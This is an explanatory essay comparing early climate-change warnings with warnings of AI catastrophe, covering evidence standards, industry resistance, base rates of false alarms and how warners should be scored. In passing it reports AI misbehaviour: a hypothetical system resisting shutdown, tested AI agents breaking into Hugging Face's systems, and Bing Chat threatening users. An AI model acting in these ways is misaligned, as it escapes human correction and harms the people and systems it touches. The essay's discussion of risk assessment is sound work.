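# Climate change as a once-theoretical risk, and what its history implies for judging early AI warnings

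## What makes a risk theoretical, and why climate history is cited in arguments about AI

A theoretical risk is a harm that people predict from a mechanism or an argument before anyone has observed it. Global warming was a theoretical risk for most of the twentieth century. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal would warm the planet. Most scientists of the next fifty years thought this could not happen, and the observations that settled the question came about a century after his calculation. People who warn of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history because it seems to show that an early warning, meaning a public or published claim that a theoretical risk deserves attention, can rest on theory and still prove right. Their critics point to the many warnings that proved wrong.

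The dispute usually begins with a ranking of the two risks. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the founding work on today's AI, said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, though he called climate change a huge risk too (Fortune, 2023). By September 2026 The Spectator Australia had made the stronger claim in a headline, *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026). The people alarmed about warming and the people alarmed about AI are mostly different groups, and Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, finds it peculiar how little they engage with each other.

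Those who object to the ranking say that scientists have measured climate harm, whereas AI catastrophe remains speculation, so AI should not come first. Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the point in September 2026. She wrote that the climate threat, unlike the one from AI, is already killing people, and she cited that summer's heatwaves in Europe. Her remarks appear in Harlan, in *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, a New York Times report that ran in Arabic translation. The measurements are easy to list. According to Kamenetz, in *The most important thing we're not talking about*, 2024 was the warmest year on record and 2025 the third-warmest, and in 2025 the United States had 23 weather disasters that each cost a billion dollars or more. (The disaster count also grows with the value of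 property in the path of storms. The temperature record does not have that weakness.)

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four other academics published a fuller version in November 2026, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They start from the premise that fears of an AI catastrophe depend on companies soon building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. Nobody can give a roadmap to AGI, they argue, so the expectation that it is near is "pure speculation" and any rational estimate of the chance of doom must be tiny. They also argue that the race to build AGI worsens climate change, and they expect AI to use 3 percent of the world's energy by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand.

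The reply is that climate change was once speculative too, and the historical record supports it. The historian Spencer Weart, in *The Discovery of Global Warming [Excerpt]*, describes Arrhenius's idea as one of many speculations about climate and not the most plausible. Weart's *A Hyperlinked History of Climate Change Science* (2007) calls even a 1967 calculation, which suggested a few degrees of warming within a century, "plainly speculative". Anyone who had applied the ranking objection in 1967 would have described the evidence fairly but misjudged the risk. Some people draw a lesson about delay instead. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, said that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate and must not do the same with AI, in remarks reposted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

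The parallel is looser than it first appears, though, because people warning about AI have predicted harm from the start, while Arrhenius predicted only a temperature. According to Weart, as late as the 1930s everyone thought it would be a good thing if the warming went on for a few centuries. The theory that proved right so early was about physics, and the alarm came decades later, once scientists had worked out what the warming might do.

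The rejoinder is that many alarms were speculative and came to nothing. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming as things people expected to end civilization, then turns to AI. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a contributor recalls living through a similar series of alarms, from school drills for a Soviet attack to nuclear winter to climate change. Harlan reports that President Trump dismissed the AI warnings as the work of the same people who had lately said climate change would end the world.

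Climate change therefore appears on both lists, as a warning that proved right and as another predicted apocalypse that did not happen. Both entries can be correct because they refer to different claims. The planet has warmed, much as scientists in the 1980s predicted. It has not become too hot for human life, which is the claim Palladium refers to. Palladium also concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend.

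### The greenhouse effect and the basic terms

Sunlight mostly passes through the air and warms the land and sea, which give the energy back as infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide (CO2) and a few other gases absorb infrared and re-emit it in all directions, including downwards. This greenhouse effect keeps the surface warmer than it would be without them. The infrared that escapes to space comes largely from high, cold air. Adding CO2 raises the level from which it escapes to where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet then takes in more energy than it gives off, and it warms until the two balance again.

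*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual rise in global average temperature if atmospheric CO2 doubles. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount, so for a sensitivity S the warming from a starting concentration C₀ to a new one C is about

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀).

If S, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, is 3°C, then the rise in CO2 from 280 parts per million before industry to 420 in the early 2020s would by itself eventually cause about 1.8°C of warming. If S is 2°C, the warming would be 1.2°C, and if S is 5°C, it would be 2.9°C. A fairly simple calculation gives about 1°C for a doubling, and the extra water vapour that warmer air holds adds another degree or so. Weart explains that S was hard to settle because clouds could push the total either way. Most models came out near 3°C, but some gave 2°C or a little less, which Weart calls costly but manageable, and others gave 5°C or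 more, which he calls an unparalleled catastrophe. Experts could therefore agree on the mechanism without knowing how much harm it would cause.

Four more terms recur in the argument:

- *Detection* means showing that an observed change is larger than natural variation would produce. A hot decade counts only if the climate's own swings would hardly ever bring one so hot.
- *Attribution* means showing what caused that change. Scientists look for a *fingerprint*, a pattern that one cause would produce and rival causes would not: added greenhouse gas warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere above it, while a brighter sun would warm both.
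- A *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even without any response. In the early 1970s some scientists warned of a new ice age, and within a few years the idea had faded.
- A *missed warning* is a correct warning that people dismissed or did not act on in time. In 1988 an international meeting of scientists called for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and emissions went on rising for decades.

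The definition of a false alarm is stricter here than in everyday use. Nuclear war has not destroyed civilization, but nobody knows whether it would have if governments had ignored the danger, so Palladium's list is not simply a list of false alarms.

The main dates in the climate record are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius calculates that added CO2 would warm the planet |
| 1938 | Guy Callendar, an engineer and amateur climatologist, argues that it is already doing so |
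| 1956 | The physicist Gilbert Plass publishes improved calculations |
| 1960 | Charles David Keeling reports that atmospheric CO2 is rising |
| 1979 | A US expert panel under Jule Charney estimates climate sensitivity |
| 1988 | The climate scientist James Hansen tells Congress that warming is under way |
| 1995 | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) finds a discernible human influence on climate |
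| 2001 | The IPCC attributes most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases, as the likely cause |
| 2021 | The IPCC calls human warming of the climate unequivocal |

### What the AI warnings claim

AI warnings describe several dangers. One is that people could misuse AI to attack hospitals and power grids, or to help design a pathogen. Another is a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* gives the standard example of a system that tries to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not then finish its task. The gravest is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop systems more capable than themselves. This could happen without malice. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, compares the situation to building a house on an ant nest, where the builders want the land and bear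 the ants no ill will.

Some of what AI warnings warn of has happened. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Hattiangadi and colleagues see the same event as reward hacking (performing a task in a way the designers did not intend) and note that robot vacuum cleaners do it too. Nobody has observed anything like the extinction that the strongest warnings describe. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because every one of them relies on assumptions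 that nobody can test.

Climate change has an observed part and an unobserved part, and much of the dispute over how to rank it against AI comes from comparing the observed harm of one with the hypothetical harm of the other. Stokes, for example, compares measured climate deaths with hypothetical AI deaths. But AI has measured deaths too. The Spectator Australia opened its case with a Russian drone whose onboard chip chose the final target in a strike that killed three civilians. Climate change is far ahead of AI in present harm, but there are no measurements of the worst case for either. Hattiangadi and colleagues call climate change an existential risk, which is itself a theoretical claim, and Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, warns fellow advocates of climate action against resting their case on the claim that "billions will die".

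The objection is stronger when it targets the link between what has been observed and what has not. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the commenter Eugene Norman responded to a parody in which someone dismisses future famine because climate change is already causing wildfires. He wrote that the analogy fails because future warming is an acceleration of present warming, whereas nothing guarantees that today's AI leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He is right about temperature, because one measurable quantity, the concentration of CO2, links present warming to the forecast, and AI has no equivalent. Chatonsky, who takes the AI risk very seriously, admits that climate science has thermometers, satellites and ice cores, while nobody has a reliable way to check whether a highly capable system shares its makers' aims. But Norman's point is weaker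 for the social effects of warming, because there is no formula for predicting whether 3°C of warming would cause a society to collapse.

### Truth, probability and action

People who argue from climate history tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a warning was true, how probable it was given the evidence at the time, and whether action was justified.

Whether a warning is true depends on what happens and on exactly what the warning claims. "CO2 will warm the planet" and "warming will end civilization" have to be judged separately, even when the same person makes both claims.

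How probable the warning was depends on what people knew when they heard it, not on whether it came true. Arrhenius proved right, but that does not mean a careful reader in 1900 should have given him high odds, just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain. One correct warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely the next one is to be correct.

Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that near-term AGI is "highly uncertain", which seems fair, but their conclusion that the chance of doom is vanishingly small does not follow. In 1988 climate modellers did not know whether clouds would strengthen or weaken the warming, and this uncertainty widened the range of outcomes in both directions. The critics have a stronger argument in the number of things that must all go wrong. If a catastrophe needs four steps and each has an even chance given the ones before, the chance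 of all four is about 6 percent, which is low but not vanishingly small. Driving it lower means showing that some particular step is nearly impossible, which is close to what Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends. Its two writers, long-time sceptics of environmental alarm, want people to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and distrust figures that only look precise.

Whether action was justified depends on the probability, but also on the stakes and on what the action costs and achieves. In the simplest version, a measure is worth taking when

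p × L × r > K,

where p is the probability that the warning is true, L the loss if it is, r the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and K its cost. Suppose p is one in twenty, L is 1,000, and a measure that costs 20 would halve the loss. It saves 25 on average, so it is worth taking, although the warning is nineteen times likelier to be false than true. Chatonsky's case has this shape. He treats climate change as the urgent certainty and AI as a bet on preventing the worst irreversible outcome, and he allows that the AI danger may turn out to be wildly overestimated.

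The weak point in such a case is often r. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which opposes the extinction debate, makes a version of this point, arguing that unknowns grow too fast over time for anyone to plan usefully around long-range forecasts of AI. Hinton said in 2023 that the remedy for climate change was obvious, to stop burning carbon, but that it was not at all clear what anyone should do about AI. Someone who shares his view of the danger could therefore still spend the next dollar on climate.

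## The case for heeding a warning before harm is observed

People who want governments to act on theoretical risks usually start by arguing about the standard of evidence. A government that waits for observed harm will act late on every harm that theory could have predicted, and by then some of the damage may be hard to undo. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this case for AI, drawing largely on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels.

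Casper and colleagues were responding to politicians, researchers and investors who had called for "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most advanced AI systems. The same year, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. Casper and colleagues don't object to using evidence, but they argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is a skewed sample of the relevant evidence.

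Casper and colleagues give several reasons for the skew in the evidence. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure, and it is easier to test a model for openly offensive statements than to trace its effects on a whole society. Past experience can also miss harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes helped cause engineers to neglect safety warnings.

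These reasons vary in strength. A company that hides bad news makes a risk look smaller than it is, but measurement difficulties can hide a benefit as easily as a harm, or hide nothing at all.

Casper and colleagues write that industries followed a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, promoting biased science and telling the public that there was not yet enough evidence to act. *America Misled* (2023), from the Center for Climate Change Communication, likewise traces the fossil fuel industry's tactics to the tobacco companies.

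To show how little the language has changed, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject blacked out and ask the reader to guess which debate each comes from. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer argued against climate action, calling the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024, members of Congress writing to Governor Newsom about the AI safety bill SB 1047 complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and worried about American competitiveness.

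The quotations are hard to tell apart, but the same sentences would also fit a warning that deserved to be dismissed. Blacking out the subject removes the only information that would show whether the warning deserved to be heeded. Earlier in the paper, Casper and colleagues caution readers against drawing conclusions from quotes out of context.

Tobacco is also an awkward example of a theoretical risk. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so a doctor who asked Congress for better evidence in 1965 was disputing a harm that researchers had already observed. Climate change in the 1980s is a closer match, because scientists knew of a mechanism but were still arguing about whether the effect had been detected.

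The historians Oreskes and Conway point out in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that early research on global warming and ozone predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that "it was the prediction that motivated people to check for damage" (quoted in Casper et al.). Few people would pay for decades of precise CO2 measurements unless they already suspected that CO2 mattered. Governments that wait for observed harm before taking a prediction seriously may never fund the research that could detect the harm. That research is useful even if the prediction is wrong, because it can reveal the error.

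### The argument step by step

Put together, the case has seven steps, and only some of them depend on history.

1. Theory can identify a serious harm before anyone has observed it. *This depends on history: greenhouse warming and ozone loss are the examples.*
2. Some harms are hard to reverse by the time anyone can observe them. *This depends on the harm. Much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries, whatever became of past warnings.*
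3. Existing evidence underrepresents risks that are new, hard to measure or embarrassing to the companies that hold the data. *This depends mainly on how research works today.*
4. People who would lose from action call for more evidence even when the risk is real. *This depends on history: tobacco and fossil fuels are the examples.*
5. So a government that always waits for observed harm will sometimes act too late. *This follows from 1 and 2, and 3 and 4 make it more common.*
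6. Some precautions cost little compared with the loss they might prevent. *This depends on the precaution.*
7. So governments should sometimes act before anyone has observed the harm. *This follows from 5 and 6.*

One good example is enough to show that theory can correctly identify a risk before the harm is observed, so a long list of false alarms cannot refute that claim. But the example shows only that this sometimes happens, and a person who accepts the argument can still think a particular warning is too improbable to act on.

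Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions on what developers may do with their systems, but not to postpone requiring developers to register those systems and report on them. The seventeen researchers they criticise also called for a registry and incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about either. Both sides would therefore look for evidence before anyone has observed a catastrophe, and they differ mainly over whether the law should require it.

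### What industry resistance proves

A warning may be false even if an industry is stalling in response to it. Companies have a motive to fight rules that would cost them money, whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a warning starts with a 10 percent chance of being true, and the affected industry resists 95 percent of true warnings and 90 percent of false ones. Learning that the industry is resisting then raises the chance only to about 10.5 percent.

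By the same reasoning, if a company would call the science unsettled whether or not the risk was real, its saying so should barely lower anyone's estimate of the risk. This is the sound part of the historical argument, and it is a reason to look for independent evidence instead of relying on the company's statements.

Motives are a poor guide to whether an argument is right. Oreskes told AFP, in *Science under fire from 'merchants of doubt'* (2012), that she did not think money was the main motive of scientists who promote doubt about climate change, and pointed instead to politics, ideology and a wish for attention. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the researchers' argument more carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

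Insiders' knowledge is better evidence than companies' public statements. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign of denial in the 1960s and 1970s and later broke with the company. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". He was in a position to know this about tobacco, but his experience there could not show that it is always true.

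Unlike with tobacco, some of the loudest warnings about AI come openly from people inside the industry. In September 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He said this while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. A warning from someone who used to be more optimistic carries more weight than one from a lifelong pessimist. But Christiano was making a judgement about systems that nobody has built, whereas Green was describing something he had done.

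### The climate parallel in recent AI warnings

Much of the AI warning is about future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The article adds that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning and at evading oversight. Someone who accepts the argument above will not be reassured by this, since people who warn about later systems do not expect harm yet. But the absence of harm is equally what we would expect if the warning were false.

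People who compare AI risk to climate change mostly draw a lesson about timing. Bill McKibben, who wrote the early climate book *The End of Nature*, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He said that because the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, it would be "smart to actually think this one through". The quote comes from a hostile source, The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, which presents him as adding to his "catalog of apocalypses", although his request was mild.

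The Ethics Centre contrasts forty years of government action on climate change, including the creation of the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions, with the handful of underfunded safety institutes working on loss of control over AI. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, seven years before it found a discernible human influence on the climate, so they were paying for an organised assessment of the risk while scientists still disputed whether that influence had been detected. The large sums came later, when the evidence was much stronger. The history of climate policy is therefore a better precedent for early assessment than for early spending.

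Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* argues that institutions discount evidence because acting before the danger is certain seems costly or alarmist, and that signs which were ambiguous at the time look unmistakable after a disaster. It calls for an early-warning mechanism for AI that would collect weak signals. The point about hindsight is right, but it also weakens the historical examples, because a reader who knows that the planet warmed will tend to find the old warnings clearer than they were.

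*Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's 2026 essay, questions whether even visible harm eventually brings action. Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 did not bring change in proportion to the problem. The essay describes the same sequence after AI agents broke into Hugging Face: shock, then the reply that the testers had deliberately switched off the guardrails, then other news. If that is right, a government that plans to wait for a disaster may not act even then.

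The essay also describes a mistake by people warning about a real danger. Climate advocates let the public come to see the 1.5°C target as a sudden threshold for catastrophe, which the science had never supported. When 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that the cause was not lost. The essay does not claim that the parallel is complete. AI may be easier to govern because it has a few leading companies, whereas climate change has billions of emitters. But restraint is harder to argue for with AI, because people claim it could cure cancer, and no one claimed that of fossil fuels.

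### Whether Arrhenius's success was useful

Some of the sharpest criticism of the climate precedent came from people who were themselves worried about AI. In their 2011 *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, Muehlhauser and Salamon discussed the possibility that AI, once it matched human intelligence, would quickly go far beyond it. To show that people can sometimes reason well about the future with little data, they offered three precedents: the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear weapons and kept his patent on the chain reaction secret from the Nazis; Arrhenius, whose estimate of the warming from doubled CO2 they put within 2°C of the truth; and a 1975 reactor safety study that anticipated details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

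Commenters on the draft objected to the Arrhenius example. One noted that nobody has yet observed a doubling of CO2, so "within 2°C" compares his estimate with modern models, which themselves span a few degrees. Another said Arrhenius was lucky that errors in his data cancelled the effects of his simplifications. A third said anyone who reads a thousand science fiction books will find one that got the future roughly right.

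Muehlhauser and Salamon had not had time to check the three cases and cut the paragraph. Two years later Luke Muehlhauser was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and he asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to develop the best objection to its mission: that nobody can know so far ahead what to do about AI. Their emails, published as Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013), in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, record what happened to the examples. Sinick thought Szilard's insight too obvious to count as a forecast. The reactor study had predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and Three Mile Island came after about 500. Had the estimate been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been about 2.5 percent. (Sinick noted that the study had not covered that type of reactor.)

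Sinick judged that Arrhenius's physics was sound but that people had largely ignored it, and that Arrhenius had badly underestimated how fast emissions would grow. Arrhenius had also expected the warming to do good, so anyone who had acted on his whole forecast would have burned more coal and done harm. Sinick concluded that the case counted against the usefulness of predicting the far future, though he said he had taken his material from Wikipedia and had not vetted it. He also granted that Arrhenius was "still a striking example" of someone who made a controversial prediction many decades ahead and was right.

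Readers of his review thought he had drawn too much from the Arrhenius case. One said Arrhenius was doing ordinary science by working out how CO2 affects climate, which is no more a far-future forecast than Newton's law of gravity. Another thought the case supported only the narrower conclusion that precise forecasts tend to fail while the general idea may hold. Several doubted that Arrhenius had been foolish to welcome warming, since he was writing not long after the cold centuries of the Little Ice Age.

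Sinick points out that people ignored Arrhenius and that Arrhenius was mistaken about the effects of warming. The first point concerns his audience, and those who want warnings heeded could also cite it to support their case. The second is more damaging, because it shows that a correct theory of the mechanism can come with bad advice. Still, the theory was of some use. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Svante Arrhenius*, he considered his climate work a hobby and was trying to explain the ice age, but the work later spurred other researchers.

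Quick reviews of old forecasts, including this one, may also be unreliable. In June 2013 Sinick looked briefly into *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on the consequences of exponential growth, judged it doomed from the start and declared the investigation complete. After reading most of the book in July, he reported that both critics and advocates had misrepresented it and that he was impressed by how carefully it qualified its claims.

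Sinick posted his list of historical cases online, as JonahS (2013), in a post also called *Can we know what to do about AI?*, and it drew the objection that applies most widely. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, replied that many of the cases are known because they were prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures among them is "almost meaningless". Another reader compared such lists to choosing ten coin flips that all came up heads. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong and said he was not simply counting. Even so, we cannot tell from a list of famous cases how often warnings from theory come true.

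## The case for discounting warnings because most past alarms failed

Sceptics of AI warnings can also point to past cases, and they have more of them. For more than a century people have predicted that one technology or another would bring disaster, and most of the disasters never came. Sceptics argue from this record that the next such prediction should start with little credibility. Careful defenders of the argument say that anyone warning about AI has to show why it differs from the earlier cases, but they don't claim that the record makes AI safe.

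Ben Landau-Taylor makes this argument in his April 2026 Palladium essay on failed apocalypses. He dates the first popular fear that technology would end civilization to the years just after the First World War. Before that, a few intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public did not. He argues that each later fear has followed much the same course. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then write vivid scenarios in which it happens within a decade or two, based on looser assumptions that they openly label as such. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenarios without the labels. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though usually no one has refuted the original reasoning.

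He thinks the mistake is in moving from "possible" to "soon". People have told stories about dangerous artificial minds since the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, so the warnings of the 2020s mainly add the claim that such minds are close. He thinks this claim rests on a feeling shared by well-informed people, who then support it with charts. One of his examples is a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She modelled a path to advanced AI that she called relatively unrealistic, choosing it because it was simpler to analyse. That does not make the forecast worthless, but such a model cannot support much confidence about a date.

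Adam Thierer (2013) made a similar case about the internet earlier, in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. He uses "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, and he lists reasons why such panics recur. Parents forget that they survived the scares of their own childhood. Bad news sells, advocacy groups raise money by frightening people, and most people think the media corrupt others more than themselves. Pessimists are also seldom held to account for their mistakes. For example, critics said that Rupert Murdoch's purchase of the satellite company DirecTV would give him unprecedented control of the media, but he agreed to give up the company about three years later.

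These pressures would produce alarm whether or not a technology was dangerous, so public alarm is weak evidence of danger, for the same reason that an industry's denials are weak evidence of safety. But this gives no reason to think the warning is false. Someone who accepts everything Thierer says about panics should ignore the panic and examine the technical case, as Landau-Taylor also recommends.

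### What a false alarm costs

The case for discounting warnings depends largely on mistaken ones doing harm. Thierer argues that they make people distrust the press and the government, so that people ignore a later, better warning, and that they draw attention away from more serious dangers.

He objects most to the strict form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may use a new technology until its developers have proved it harmless. No developer can do that, because a critic can always think of another possible harm. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that a society unwilling to try new things also keeps its existing hazards. For example, rejecting a new drug because it may have side effects leaves patients with the disease, which is usually worse.

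CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington policy institute, adds that rules based on exaggerated fear would slow the economy and hurt poorer people more than elites. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, warns of "ossification", in which procedures become so burdensome that agencies cannot or will not update their rules. Ossification makes some precautions hard to reverse, like the harms cited in the case for acting early.

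These costs come mainly from bans and restrictions, and are much smaller for the registration and incident reporting that Casper and colleagues want. Thierer prefers education, labelling and transparency to restriction, though he would make few such measures mandatory.

He also makes a concession that matters more for AI than for the internet. Society lets people learn to use hammers by hitting their thumbs, he writes, but a ban may be right for uranium in private hands because the possible destruction is too great. He calls such cases extreme, but people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors, and the gravest AI warnings are about errors they would not survive.

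### What the inference needs

Written out, the argument from track record has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most past predictions that a technology would cause disaster were wrong.
2. The AI warning belongs with those predictions.
3. Nothing else known about AI makes its warning much likelier to be true than they were.
4. So the AI warning is probably wrong.

The first premise needs a base rate, meaning the share of past warnings that turned out to be wrong. Thierer and Landau-Taylor give only examples. Their examples show that alarms can fail, just as Arrhenius's work shows that a theory can succeed, and warnings about tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol also proved right. Estimating the rate would require choosing the warnings before knowing how they turned out.

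The record of past alarms is also distorted in both directions. People forget failed panics, which makes warners look more reliable than they were. They also forget the work that prevented disasters, which can make a sound warning look like a false alarm. Pollution, like nuclear war, therefore does not clearly belong on Landau-Taylor's list of failed alarms. He says himself that most wealthy countries required the clean-up in the 1970s.

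The second premise needs a fair reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison. Thierer lists many cases, but most concern local harms, often to children. The fears about railways and electric wiring, which sceptics of AI warnings often mention, were also about local harms. People feared that trains would drive passengers mad and that wires would electrocute people, but few if any expected either to end the human race. Experts also often reassured the public during past alarms, as physicists did in 2008 when a lawsuit claimed that a new particle collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. With AI, some of the leading experts are giving the warnings.

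The term "technopanic" has broadened since 2013, when Thierer defined technopanics as responses to new media or technologies, "especially by the young". In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the term to AI and call 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for it. They quote the old definition but leave out "especially by the young". Thierer had illustrated the term with fears about video games and online predators. It now covers a warning of human extinction, and the failure of the earlier alarms does not automatically count against that warning.

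Landau-Taylor's class is a better match. The physicists who feared nuclear fallout and the zoologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation, were experts warning of global catastrophe, so the objection that past panics were local and calmed by experts does not apply to them. But the class is small, and its members are not independent of one another. By Landau-Taylor's account, Ehrlich was also one of the chief organisers of the nuclear winter campaign. The class also has a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Every extinction warning on any list is therefore one that has not come true.

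How past warnings are scored also matters. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. It did not, and Landau-Taylor counts the prediction as a failure, though he credits the interwar warners with foreseeing the bombing of cities. He puts the death toll of the Second World War at about seven percent of Europe's population. Someone who had dismissed Baldwin's speech entirely would have been right that civilization would survive, but badly wrong about the danger over the next thirteen years.

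History cannot establish the third premise. Landau-Taylor expects the AI warning to fail because its supporters have not shown that the danger is near. This argument is about AI, and past worries about overpopulation make it no stronger or weaker.

Some critics avoid the problem of classes by judging a warner on his own past predictions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this for Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings inspired much of the organised warning about extinction from AI. Its writer first meant to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career, using the examples that came to mind, but then realised it would be hard to defend the claim that these had been Yudkowsky's main beliefs. Judging a person on his own record is fairer than comparing him with Ehrlich,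 but the result still depends on which predictions the critic picks.

### The demand for a date

Sceptics often ask a warner to name the date at which he would admit error. Landau-Taylor explains that they do so because careful warners speak only of scenarios that could happen, so nobody can ever publicly prove them wrong. Yudkowsky makes a point of not giving dates. The complaint is fair, because listeners cannot check a claim that no event could count against.

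Some people who warn about AI do give dates. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong before 2043. After critics took the title of the scenario *AI 2027* for a firm prediction, its team explained that 2027 was only the most likely single year. The team's median estimates for when AGI would arrive ranged from 2028 to 2032, so people will be able to check them fairly soon.

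Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely in any one year but possible in every year should not be expected to name a date. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had only said each time that the dose might be dangerous, so the safe doses did not prove him wrong.

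Alexander says that opponents of SB 1047 reasoned like the patient. They argued that people had worried about AI systems trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations and then with 10²⁴, and both had proved safe, so there was no reason to worry about 10²⁵.

He does not excuse every repeated warning. The doctor's case works because some dose of any drug is toxic, so the risk has to rise with the dose. A commentator who announces before every election that the winner will become a dictator has no such excuse, and listeners should trust her less each time. How much less depends on the odds she gave. Suppose one person puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent per occasion, another puts it at zero, and you initially think each is equally likely to be right. After three occasions without a disaster, your confidence in the first person should fall only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. If the first person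 had said 90 percent, it should fall to about 0.1 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the twenty or thirty years that, according to Landau-Taylor, people give a predicted apocalypse to arrive. After thirty quiet years, someone who had warned of a 2 percent risk each year would still deserve about 35 percent confidence against a rival who had said zero. A public that drops the subject at that point treats a modest warning as if it had been a confident one. It would be better to ask people who give warnings for a probability for each period instead of a date, since anyone could then work out how much credibility they had lost.

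The shepherd boy in the fable was lying, but people now accuse honest warners of crying wolf too. An honest lookout will often raise false alarms, because even a small chance of losing the flock justifies calling the villagers. Thierer would answer that villagers stop coming after dozens of wasted trips. Each false alarm therefore does real harm beyond the wasted trip.

It is harder to settle whether AI is like the drug or like the elections. Alexander thinks it is like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. He was right about hacking, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. But being able to hack is far from being able to end civilization, and the drug analogy does not show that one must lead to the other.

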